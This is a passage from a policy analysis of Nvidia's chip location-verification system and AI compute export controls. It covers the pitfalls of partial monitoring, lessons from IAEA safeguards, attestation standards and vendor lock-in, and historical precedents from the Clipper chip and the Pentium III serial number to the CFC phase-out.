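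A domestic law that bound all five would raise the figure to about 36 percent, but it would still leave Google DeepMind completely outside and Anthropic mostly outside. The chips Nvidia did not design would provide about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 1 million is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

A single large pool of unchecked chips could be enough to break a limit on training, so the percentage of computing covered is the wrong measure for such a limit. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a regime with 99 percent coverage would have missed 200,000 of them, enough for several GPT-4-sized runs at once. Catching half of all smuggled chips would be a success, but if a regime supervised only half of all frontier training, the main effect would be that dishonest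 developers trained on chips it didn't cover.

### How partial coverage misleads

Reports come from the operators who comply. Suppose there are 1 million restricted GPUs in South-East Asia, and operators report on 80,000 of them, all of which are where they should be. Officials can truthfully announce that all monitored chips passed. If smugglers then take 50,000 of the 920,000 unreported GPUs, officials could truthfully make the same announcement the following year.

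The 80,000 GPUs that reported are a biased sample, because anyone planning to move a chip would avoid being among them. If inspectors had instead chosen just 300 of the million GPUs at random, they would probably have found about 15 missing. Had they found none missing, they could have been 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the million were missing. The 80,000 reports can't support that kind of conclusion, despite their number. Better monitoring can even make the bias worse, because it drives smugglers towards unmonitored chips and so makes the monitored ones look more secure.

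Officials who took the record at face value might make two bad decisions. BIS has few people to send abroad, so it might cut inspections in a country whose neoclouds all report good results. It might also relax export limits, which the Chip Security Act encourages by calling for any recommendations from Commerce on easing exports for companies that use the mechanisms. Easing exports of monitored chips to monitored customers may be reasonable, but it would be a mistake to relax the limits for a whole country because its monitored customers had behaved well.

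The risk that officials will rely too heavily on incomplete reports about AI chips has been argued but not observed. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a regime which can't find hidden facilities "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Their warning comes from an analysis of how facilities could be detected, not from a study of what officials did with incomplete reports. Nvidia announced its wider requirement less than a week ago, so nobody has had time to rely on it too heavily. Evidence of what happens over decades has to come from another technology.

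### The precedent of nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to verify that countries are not using civilian material for weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated almost entirely on declared material and sites. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information about where to look.

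Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted these inspections. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors checked its declared reactor fuel and found it all in place. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider access, and in 1991 its inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq had built industrial enrichment plants at sites it had never declared, and had done some of the research at Tuwaitha, a complex inspectors had been visiting for years.

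The inspectors' earlier finding about the declared fuel was correct, but it didn't cover the undeclared plants. Likewise, a perfect record among reporting GPUs is not evidence about the rest.

The case is weaker evidence that clean reports make governments relax. Some governments distrusted Iraq throughout, and Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. Western companies sold Iraq equipment that it used in the secret programme, but commercial and political motives could explain those sales without false reassurance from the IAEA.

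The agency responded by widening what it looked for. In 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, which countries can accept on top of ordinary safeguards. It requires them to declare much more, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries now have such a protocol in force.

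The IAEA also changed how it words its conclusions. For a country with only an ordinary safeguards agreement, it concludes at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if the country has an Additional Protocol and the agency has looked for undeclared activity. BIS could easily do the same and never say a country's chips are accounted for when it means only the monitored ones.

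The comparison with AI chips breaks down in several places:

- **Legality.** Iraq broke its obligations by hiding its plants. Most of the computing power outside an Nvidia-only regime would be there lawfully, because the rules exempt its owners. Better detective work would not close that gap.
- **Traces.** Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth. Chips leave nothing comparable, and small facilities are hard to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need distinctive cooling equipment, but that 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with no visible sign of what was inside.
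- **Supply.** Iraq mined some of its own uranium, whereas nearly all advanced AI chips come from TSMC. A regulator could therefore learn how many chips exist, which nuclear inspectors could not do for uranium. Huawei's chips are the main exception.
- **Ageing.** Highly enriched uranium stays useful for as long as anyone keeps it. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, so a hidden stock of chips gradually loses its value for frontier training.

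On balance, chips should be easier to count than uranium but harder to find once they go missing, so it is more important to record them from the start.

### How to reduce the error

Partial data is still useful to an investigator. When monitored GPUs vanish, the names of the buyer, the lender and the freight company may lead BIS to unmonitored chips that the same parties bought, financed or shipped. The data is misleading only when officials use it to estimate how much smuggling there is, or to argue that there is none.

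The easiest safeguard is to publish the total number of chips alongside the number that passed. Reporting that 80,000 of about 1 million GPUs passed shows a gap that the 80,000 figure alone would hide. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to each customer and could give BIS the total, even if the details stayed confidential.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version for training agreements. A data centre would keep a record of what its chips had computed, and inspectors would verify as much of it as they could. The operator would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. A regime that used this test would be judged by how much computing it had not checked. In the original illustration, where 8 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents are covered, that would be 18.4 million H100-equivalents.

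A registry would provide a total for the chips that Nvidia did not design. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every new chip from the factory to a data centre is feasible, because so few companies make the essential parts. Chips already sold are harder to register. Epoch AI used public sources to identify which company owned each of most of these chips, but it could identify the building for only 15 percent. Of the chips it could not trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller and unknown owners elsewhere.

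If the world's computing power keeps doubling every nine months, chips sold before a registry began would provide only about 6 percent of the total three years later. Those chips would still provide nearly as much computing power as they did at the start.

The remaining safeguard is random inspection, which can show whether the monitored chips are typical of the rest. It needn't be expensive, because estimating the diversion rate takes far fewer visits than catching as many diverted chips as possible, which was the goal in the studies that found inspections costlier than location pings. If Epoch AI's median is right, the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had about a sixth as much computing power as all the chips outside the United States and China. A few hundred random checks would very likely detect a loss that large. Inspectors would also learn something if a buyer had disappeared from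 its registered address.

However, inspectors can only draw a random sample from a list, so the sample can't include chips that never entered the registry. Sampling also can't rule out small losses. If 300 checks found every chip in place, up to 1 percent could still be missing. That would be a great improvement on the present uncertainty for export control, but for a worldwide limit on training, it could mean that unknown parties hold 200,000 H100-equivalents.

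## Would Nvidia's design become the standard for its rivals?

Nvidia's rivals are more likely to have to copy its reports than its chips. They probably won't need to copy the chips, because much of the method by which Nvidia's GPUs prove their identity already follows open standards. But if BIS trains its auditors on Fleet Intelligence and approves exports based on what it shows, Nvidia's report format could become a de facto standard, meaning one that everyone follows because the market or regulators settled on it, without a standards body choosing it.

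### Who controls each part

A system for checking chip locations has six main parts. Nvidia has a strong hold on some of them and little hold on others.

| Part | Who controls it in Nvidia's system | Could a rival use its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip | Nvidia, which certifies each GPU's key | Yes, and it would have to |
| Attestation protocol | A standards body (the messages) and Nvidia (the results) | Yes |
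| Software agent | Nvidia, which publishes the code | Yes |
| Landmark servers | Nvidia, as far as outsiders can tell | Yes, or all vendors could share them |
| Database of permitted locations | Nobody yet | Several databases would work badly |
| Channel to BIS | Nvidia, which signs the report | Only if BIS accepts other formats |

The private key is the part of Nvidia's design that rivals are least likely to adopt. Nvidia says in its documentation for switch systems that only the component itself can use its private key, and that an Nvidia certificate authority certifies the key. AMD would have to set up its own authority, since it would almost certainly not let Nvidia decide which AMD chips were genuine. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose could weaken Nvidia's control even over its own GPUs, because a regulator could hold the fingerprint records itself.

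The agent's published code gives rivals only part of Nvidia's design. Nvidia released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, so AMD could legally copy it, change it and sell the result. But the agent also needs Nvidia's attestation software and a GPU management package that Nvidia labels proprietary. AMD could reuse the code that packages and sends data, but would have to rewrite the code that communicates with the chip. Nvidia keeps the cloud service, the method of estimating location and the key that signs the final report.

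Landmark servers are much easier to share, since they can measure how quickly any vendor's chips respond. They can also ping one another, which would expose any server that misreported its location.

The database is harder to divide. A basic smuggling check needs only a list of forbidden countries, but checking that a GPU is at its licensed site requires a record of where each chip belongs. IAPS mentioned such a registry as a possibility in 2024. CSET recommends that a single entity know each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. It could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Designers are a poor choice for second-hand chips, because Nvidia has no contract with someone who buys a used GPU from a bankrupt neocloud.

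Nvidia's format is most likely to spread through the reports that chipmakers send to BIS. AMD could easily produce a signed report, but an official who has read 200 Nvidia reports may send AMD's back if it arranges the same facts differently. Nvidia's format could become the standard this way without anyone choosing it.

### How open the identity check already is

SPDM, a protocol from the industry standards body DMTF, specifies how one component requests another's certificate and firmware measurements. Nvidia's GPUs, switches and BlueField-3 network processor all respond to SPDM requests. AMD has designed its server processors to use SPDM to authenticate attached devices, so the two companies' products already share a protocol for the most basic step in verifying a component.

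DICE, a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, describes a way to create the key. The chip derives it from a secret unique to that chip and a measurement of the first firmware it runs. If someone alters that firmware, the chip derives a different key, which doesn't match the old certificate. Google has published open-source code for DICE. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that BlueField-3 follows a draft of the specification, so it puts one value in a field reserved for another. The difference is small, but a strict checking program written by someone else could reject the certificate because of it.

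The RATS framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) separates the device that provides evidence, the verifier that checks it and the party that relies on the result. It has further roles for supplying certificates and reference values. A different organisation can fill each role. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia is the verifier and also supplies the certificates and reference values, while BIS would rely on the result.

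Nvidia only partly follows the IETF's formats. The results listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* mix a standard field for the nonce with fields whose names begin "x-nvidia", which a program built for another vendor's chips would not recognise. The IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a working group's wiki page, examines reference values for an Nvidia networking device, and a reviewer there suggests a "more practical/standard choice" for attaching the signing certificate. Differences like these are easy to fix before thousands of companies write software that depends on them.

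One of the five people who wrote the RATS architecture worked for Huawei, so Chinese regulators might accept it more readily than a framework from Nvidia. That doesn't mean Huawei's Ascend chips use it.

Caliptra works at a lower level, in the circuit that protects the key. Phoronix's *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust* reports that the four companies intended it for future processors, GPUs, network cards and other components. Amazon, which has its own Nitro attestation format, was not part of the announcement. According to a presentation from the open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance (2025), a consortium governs Caliptra 2.0's core firmware, and the design creates a DICE identity each time the chip starts. Reviewers under an Open Compute Project programme have audited the circuit and the firmware.

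A company can back Caliptra without shipping it in every chip. Caliptra's open circuit design also doesn't determine who certifies the keys, so a GPU that contains it could still depend on an Nvidia certificate. None of these four standards specifies how to prove a chip's location by timing its replies, so BIS has no open alternative to adopt for that function.

An outside company can check the evidence from an Nvidia GPU, but it still depends on Nvidia for the data needed to do so. Nvidia's software kit lets customers check a GPU's evidence on their own machines, according to Nvidia's *GPU Evidence Verification*, and Intel offers a similar local check in its Trust Authority service. But Intel's checker still has to get the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

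### Why an early design can last

Research on network effects helps explain how a design can hold its place after better ones appear. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) examines products that become more valuable as more people use them. It finds that firms with large existing networks tend to oppose making their products compatible with rivals', even where compatibility would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

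Fleet Intelligence has some network effects. Nvidia plans to gather anonymous data on faults across all the GPUs it monitors and use them to predict failures. Each additional GPU could improve the predictions for everyone else, and a new tool from AMD would start with little data. But this advantage applies to maintenance, and location checks don't become much more accurate when another neocloud joins.

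Farrell and Saloner (1985) explained why firms may not switch to a new standard even when all of them would gain. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, each firm knows its own preference but is unsure of the others'. No firm wants to move first and end up alone on the new standard, so the industry can stay with the inferior one. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they showed that an old technology's existing users can also prevent a switch, because the first people to adopt a new technology have few others to share it with.

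BIS may be the user most at risk of lock-in. A neocloud can install a second agent in an afternoon, but BIS would have licence conditions that refer to Nvidia's fields, auditors who know Nvidia's error codes and several years of records in Nvidia's format. With a small budget and few technical staff, it would have good reason to delay switching.

However, the market is growing, and today's chips will soon provide only a small part of the world's computing power. A poor choice fused into current hardware would therefore quickly lose importance, provided the rules let designers make a better one in the next generation.

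### When the leader acts before the regulator

A firm can also gain from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) set out this argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Rivals with higher costs must charge more or sell less, and the leading firm can then raise its price or take their customers. The leading firm doesn't have to lose money first, as it would if it tried to drive out competitors by selling below cost.

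The cost of building a monitoring system is largely fixed, so small sellers would pay the most per chip. Suppose a certified system costs $50 million to develop. At late-2025 shipment rates, Nvidia could spread that over almost 12 million H100-equivalents a year, at about $4 each. AMD would pay about $55 each, which it could easily afford. A start-up that sold 10,000 would pay $5,000 each, which could be more than a tenth of the price. The start-up might need to buy its system from another company, and if the only approved system were Nvidia's, it would depend on its largest competitor.

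A leader's early action can make the eventual rule weaker or stricter, depending on what the leader would gain. *Quality Leadership When Regulatory Standards Are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two firms that sell products of different quality while a regulator prepares a minimum standard. If the higher-quality firm can commit to its quality before the regulator sets the minimum, the regulator chooses a weaker one than it otherwise would, and society is worse off. The higher-quality firm benefits because a weak minimum leaves a wide quality gap between the two products, so the firms compete less fiercely on price.

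This result comes from a model whose assumptions only partly fit chip monitoring. Customers in the model will pay more for quality, but few neoclouds would pay more to be tracked. The model's treatment of commitment fits better. Once Nvidia has put its tool on a million GPUs, a rule requiring something stronger would force all the customers using it to change, and Commerce might decide that the improvement was not worth the disruption.

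*The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Regulatory Standards* (Puller, 2006) describes how early action can instead lead to a stricter rule. In the paper, the regulator sets its standard after seeing what technology firms have developed, so firms may hold back for fear of a tougher standard. But when firms compete with one another, one of them may innovate to bring about the tougher standard because it will hurt its rivals more than itself.

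Both effects could operate on the same rule. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already estimates location, so a strict requirement for such software would cost Nvidia little and its rivals more. Nvidia does not want to build tamper-resistant meters or licences that unlock a chip, and a working location tool would help it argue that the government needs nothing further. The resulting rule would probably be strict only about what Fleet Intelligence does well. There is no evidence yet that Nvidia is pursuing this. If the Chip Security Act passes, Nvidia's comments on Commerce's proposed rule would be a good place to look for it.

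### A seller that checks its own customers

Nvidia loses revenue when it finds that a customer is diverting chips. An order for 10,000 GPUs at $40,000 each is worth $400 million, and the employee who flags it may have colleagues who earn commission on the sale. The Heritage Foundation contrasts Nvidia's past denials of diversion with a single smuggling ring's $2.5 billion in sales.

Nvidia also has incentives to comply. Exporters face fines and prison sentences for knowingly breaking the law, and Congress is now watching Nvidia closely. Nvidia's board has created a committee on national security and export controls, and Martin reports that a new team will test the security risk of products, services and customers. Nvidia says the head of that team and the chief security officer will both report to Huang, so he will be responsible for both sales and the checks on them.

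Governments often make sellers check their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering and exporters do when they screen buyers. Nvidia knows its hardware and its buyers better than BIS does, so excluding it would waste that knowledge. Relying on the seller becomes a problem when it also designs the test, runs the equipment and decides who has passed.

The checks also give Nvidia commercially valuable information. Nvidia says its attestation service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. The company also sees neoclouds' customer lists and, as Faisal reports, can take back the GPUs it has allocated if a data centre falls behind schedule. A neocloud might reasonably worry that buying AMD accelerators would count against it, whatever Nvidia intended. AMD would have even more reason to refuse Nvidia's tool, because it would show Nvidia the size and location of AMD customers'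 fleets.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, seeks to allay privacy concerns by arguing that companies like Nvidia already collect far more invasive data about their customers than the act would require. This data collection is also a reason to keep the location check separate from the maintenance service, so that a neocloud could satisfy BIS without sending Nvidia data on its GPUs' workload and temperature.

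To address the conflict of interest, CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS operate both the landmark servers and the servers that receive the reports. Investigators would then have a record kept by someone other than the seller. They now depend on Nvidia for much of the evidence. That is partly why Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, told Huang he would demand that the company preserve all its relevant documents, as Hendrix's transcript shows.

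Like Intel's checker, the operator would not be fully independent, because Nvidia would still certify the keys, supply the reference values for new firmware and decide when to revoke a certificate. Nvidia could make an honest customer's GPU fail the check by revoking its certificate. BIS could limit this dependence by recording each GPU's public key at export, requiring designers to deposit their reference values with the operator, and having the operator log every revocation with a reason. The same terms could apply to AMD and Google.

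### Companies that sell location checks

A third-party operator would have its own interests. In February 2026, GeoComply, which sells location checks, and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, published a paper urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. GeoComply promotes its services on its website to betting and streaming companies, which have to know where their users are. Requiring location checks on chips could open another market for the company.

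In their paper, GeoComply and the American Security Fund expect location verification to become the main way of complying with the act, and they want "trusted entities" to control the landmark servers. They don't propose GeoComply for the job, but it would be an obvious bidder. They also cite financial sanctions as a precedent, because the Treasury recommends that online financial firms use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places. The precedent is relevant, but the recommendation also creates demand for GeoComply's kind of product.

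Other vendors share this interest. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* summarises news that six technology-tracking firms endorsed the bill.

Much of the GeoComply paper's technical case agrees with work by IAPS and CSET, which don't sell tracking. But the paper is overconfident about the security of the chip's private key, where a customer would most want caution. It calls the key "unextractable" and concludes that nobody can make a chip appear closer than it is. That conclusion fails if a smuggler with physical access extracts the key, which Tee and Happel warn is possible.

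BIS should therefore use vendors' expertise without letting them judge how well their own products work. It could award a competitive, fixed-term operating contract, own the data and the report format, and pay a different organisation to attack the system. Otherwise, BIS might replace its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on a tracking company.

### Is one design safer than several?

Nvidia's security argument against kill switches also counts against a single monitoring design for the whole industry, since one flaw would affect every vendor. Something similar happened with chips from the German company Infineon. Nemec, Sys, Svenda and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that a faulty Infineon software library produced keys an attacker could work out. Many manufacturers had used the library, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity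 cards.

Using several designs limits the damage from any one flaw but increases the chance that at least one design has a flaw. If each design has a 10 percent chance of a serious break in a given year, a system with one shared design has a 10 percent chance of failing entirely. With five independent designs, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one fails is 41 percent.

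Whether one shared design or several separate ones would be worse depends on whether smugglers or developers can switch to a broken design. Most smugglers want Nvidia's chips, so a flaw in Amazon's system would do little harm to export control. It could do more harm to a limit on training, because a developer could move its hidden training to whichever chips had the broken check. Several designs would also need several audits, and BIS would struggle to pay for five good ones.

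Separate designs can share a weakness. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues built a device for less than $1,000 that read a server's memory traffic, and used it to recover secret keys from both Intel and AMD systems. The two companies had developed their protections separately but encrypted memory in a similar way.

A reasonable compromise would be to share the specification and the outside audits, and let each company build its own product and certify its own keys. Caliptra is close to this, although companies that use its actual circuit would also share its flaws. Engineers can't patch code permanently fixed in the silicon, so a serious error there would last as long as the chips. Caliptra has its own channel for publishing vulnerabilities, which should help every adopter learn of a flaw at the same time.

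### Could BIS replace Nvidia's design later?

A de facto standard may well be better than no standard. Smugglers are moving chips now, and committees often take years to agree on a specification. Fleet Intelligence is already in use, and even a flawed location check from Nvidia would catch some diversion that nothing else would. Using the check would also show BIS which facts it needs in a report, while a committee might guess wrong.

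That argument for starting with Nvidia's design depends on BIS being able to change the design later. The most important condition is a performance-based rule, which sets the required result and lets each firm choose its method. For example, BIS could require a system to detect, within a week, 95 percent of test moves out of a permitted country, and approve any tool that did so. The Chip Security Act allows this approach, but that would help little if officials accepted only one tool in practice.

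CSET recommends a similar start. Each responsible company would use the method it preferred during a testing period, after which BIS could mandate the most suitable one or keep the choice open. The danger is that BIS might then favor Nvidia's method because Nvidia will have the most data, simply from having started first. BIS could guard against this by mandating a method only after at least two companies had independently made it work on their own chips. The IETF similarly asks for at least two independent implementations that work together before it promotes a specification to a full internet standard.

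The records also have to remain usable after a change of supplier. BIS should own the database of permitted locations and publish a vendor-neutral report format, with Nvidia-specific fields optional. If only Nvidia held the history of where its chips had been, replacing its service would mean losing evidence that investigators need for old cases.

Approval of any tool should also expire, perhaps after three years, unless BIS renews it after a new attack test. BIS would then have to actively decide to keep Nvidia's design, rather than keeping it by default. Three years would give designers time to put better-protected keys into a new generation of chips, and rivals would know when they could next compete to replace the tool.

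## What happened when earlier controls began with one leading firm?

Rivals rarely copied a leading firm's control unless a government made them. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, the Clipper encryption chip in an AT&T telephone device and Intel's processor serial number all stalled. Limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and on sales of chipmaking machines spread because governments imposed them on competitors too. The Nvidia-first strategy relies on showing that a control works, but such evidence had surprisingly little effect on the outcome in any of these cases.

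### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people were buying so many graphics cards to mine Ether, the Ethereum network's currency, that gamers struggled to find any. Miners repeat a calculation in the hope of earning coins. On 18 February Nvidia announced that the driver software for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and halve the card's hash rate, the number of attempts it makes per second. Nvidia would instead sell miners a separate product line, as Wuebbling explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021).

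In *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, AnandTech doubted that Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining would last, because miners who broke one version of the driver could keep using it. Nvidia said the card's chip and firmware also helped enforce the limit. Within weeks, though, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally removed it. Geeks3D's *NVIDIA CMP HX (Cryptocurrency Mining GPU) and GeForce Anti-Mining Feature* (2021) reported that a card with this driver made up to 41 million mining attempts per second, about twice the limited rate.

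Nvidia kept the limit and in May extended it to newly made cards of three other models, according to NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards it had already sold kept their full speed.

AMD, Nvidia's only serious rival in graphics cards, refused to limit cryptocurrency mining on its own cards. The Block's *AMD says it won't try and stop crypto miners* (2021) reported on 19 March that a product manager had said, "We will not be blocking any workload." PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining* notes that Nvidia had accidentally switched off its own limiter by then, but AMD objected to blocking customers' work at all, so a sturdier limiter would probably not have changed its mind. No law required a limiter, and AMD could sell to the miners Nvidia was turning away.

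In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, and the limit lost its purpose.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephones. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the National Security Agency (NSA) designed a replacement chip known as Clipper. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's unique key, an arrangement called key escrow. Police with a court order could combine the halves and listen to calls.

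The government gave AT&T a commercial reason to go first. In February 1993, the FBI's director, Sessions (1993), sent the White House a briefing that set out a plan to buy 9,000 of the devices at about $1,000 each. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that AT&T agreed to use Clipper and recalled the version without it.

Clipper became an official federal standard in February 1994, but even federal agencies could choose whether to use it. Officials told the committee behind the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that they hoped it would become a de facto standard among private buyers too, but it never came close. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 of the devices in four versions. Two versions had no Clipper chip, so the leading firm was selling an alternative to the control it had introduced. US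 government customers bought most of the units that relied on Clipper alone. Blaze records that no other company ever produced a full product based on the scheme.

The control also had a technical flaw. In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T's research laboratories, found that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while making the government's access useless. The discovery made the front page of the *New York Times*, but it did not necessarily kill the policy.

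In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin tested that explanation by interviewing 11 people involved, including former officials, industry executives and privacy campaigners. None named Blaze's flaw as the deciding factor. Most gave the most weight to objections from companies, which feared that foreign customers would refuse products the American government could unlock. The NSA's Richard George gave more weight to court rulings against the encryption rules. The interviews can't settle the matter, because they relied on memories from about 25 years later and only a fifth of the people approached took part. But the government kept promoting key escrow for three years after Blaze's discovery, which also suggests that the flaw wasn't decisive.

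Foreign customers could buy encryption elsewhere. A trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones. Software was also making encryption almost free, while Clipper required a special chip. Even so, the NSA's former general counsel, Stewart Baker, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's claim that key escrow would ruin foreign sales. Chip companies now make similar predictions about location checks, and Commerce would do well to ask for figures to support them.

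Officials also tried using export licences as a reward. From October 1996, a company could export stronger encryption than before if it promised to build products that let officials recover keys. The concession would last two years, and the company had to show progress every six months to keep its licence. Eleven companies, including IBM and Apple, formed an alliance to develop such products, and membership later passed 50. Jarvis and Martin could not establish whether the members intended to deliver. The chief executive of one member, the encryption company RSA, attacked the policy in the *New York Times* within a year.

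In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. The American policy collapsed around the same time. BIS could face the same problem if it offered faster licences to chip designers that promised location checks. Rewarding a designer only after its system had passed a test would be safer.

### Intel's processor serial number

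In January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III, its next processor, would carry a unique number that software could read. The company suggested that online shops could use the number to help confirm a customer's identity and businesses could use it to keep track of their computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott within days because websites might use the same number to track people across the internet.

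Intel responded with a program that let owners switch the number off. In February, shortly before the processor went on sale, the German computer magazine *c't* reported that other software could switch it back on without the owner's knowledge. Intel kept the number in the Pentium III but dropped it from the Pentium 4 in 2000.

The number was also poor evidence of a chip's identity. The chip did not cryptographically sign it, so software could report a false one. Fleet Intelligence has the same weakness on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

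AMD never adopted Intel's processor serial number. Transmeta, a small processor company, did, which shows that a rival could copy the feature fairly easily. But AMD had little reason to do so, because buyers were threatening to boycott Intel over it and no government required it.

Chip-level identity eventually spread through the computer industry in a different form. Intel, AMD, Microsoft and others founded the Trusted Computing Group in 2003 to set common specifications for protected keys, and most new PCs now contain a security module built to those specifications. The group's designs also include ways to make a machine harder for outsiders to track. Intel's rivals accepted a shared specification they had helped write, after ignoring the one Intel introduced alone.

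### DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and almost a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

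Only the later of two attempts to control CFCs spread widely. In the 1970s American consumer companies and then federal regulators largely eliminated CFCs from aerosols. DuPont had opposed regulation. The main European governments rejected the American approach, and their producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that the American limits cost DuPont and other US manufacturers 20 percent of the global market. The lost demand also left them with too much capacity, and real prices did not rise for more than a decade.

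That experience gave DuPont a reason to want any further limits to be global. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, the company expected strict domestic rules. In September 1986 it publicly supported limiting CFC production worldwide. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty requiring a 50 percent cut. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported unexpectedly large ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. The treaty's members agreed in June 1990 to phase them out by 2000.

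DuPont changed its position partly for profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could afford to develop them. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Its support for the treaty also depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

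DuPont's managers said the evidence on ozone had driven the 1988 decision, and that nobody discussed the decision's financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had already settled the commercial question in 1986. Both accounts could be true, and the order of events makes it hard to say how far DuPont would have gone without the new science.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how the other producers came to accept controls. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Germany's Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, then went further than DuPont by announcing in April 1989 that it would stop production by 1995. CFCs brought in only about 0.5 percent of Hoechst's revenue, which made them easier to give up. Falkner argues that these decisions made tougher limits politically possible,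 because governments could no longer assume that a phase-out was impractical.

DuPont's public commitment was useful evidence that compliance was feasible, though the company made it before most of the substitutes were on sale. The firm with the most to lose had said it could comply, which gave regulators a reason to tighten the rule. Nvidia's adoption of Fleet Intelligence could help supporters of location checks in much the same way.

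The companies that bought CFCs then chose replacements that suited them, and often these weren't DuPont's:

- European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's substitutes.
- Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to avoid cleaning them at all. World consumption of the CFC they had used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.
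- Most makers of refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment stayed with the chemical companies' substitutes. In Germany, however, hydrocarbon refrigerators, which Greenpeace had promoted, took 90 percent of the household market by 1996.

The treaty allowed this variety because it limited the chemicals without prescribing replacements. DuPont later called governments' freedom to choose their own regulations a key aspect of the protocol. A performance-based rule for AI chips would leave designers similar freedom.

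DuPont's experience also shows that a firm that invites regulation can't count on getting the version it wanted. In 1990 Congress taxed some of the extra profit from scarce CFCs and limited several of the substitutes the company had planned to sell.

### Export controls on chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking equipment began with one country's firms rather than a single firm. The October 2022 restrictions on selling AI chips to China also covered this equipment. The equipment rules first applied to American manufacturers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Their main foreign rivals, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, could still sell much of their equipment to China.

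American officials knew that Dutch and Japanese suppliers could undermine the controls. An analysis on JD Supra suggested that the controls could set China's chip industry back a decade, but that the industry might recover within a couple of years with Dutch and Japanese help. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the policy could have "backfired disastrously" if those countries had moved to replace the American suppliers.

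Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement with the United States on 27 January 2023 to join its controls, according to Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), although some officials told CSIS it was better described as an "understanding" with details still to settle. The Dutch trade minister outlined her country's measures on 8 March, and they took effect on 1 September. Japan announced its own on 31 March. Deloitte's *Global Trade Advisory Alert* (2023) reports that from 23 July Japan controlled 23 categories of equipment and related technology, including machines for cleaning, etching and testing chips.

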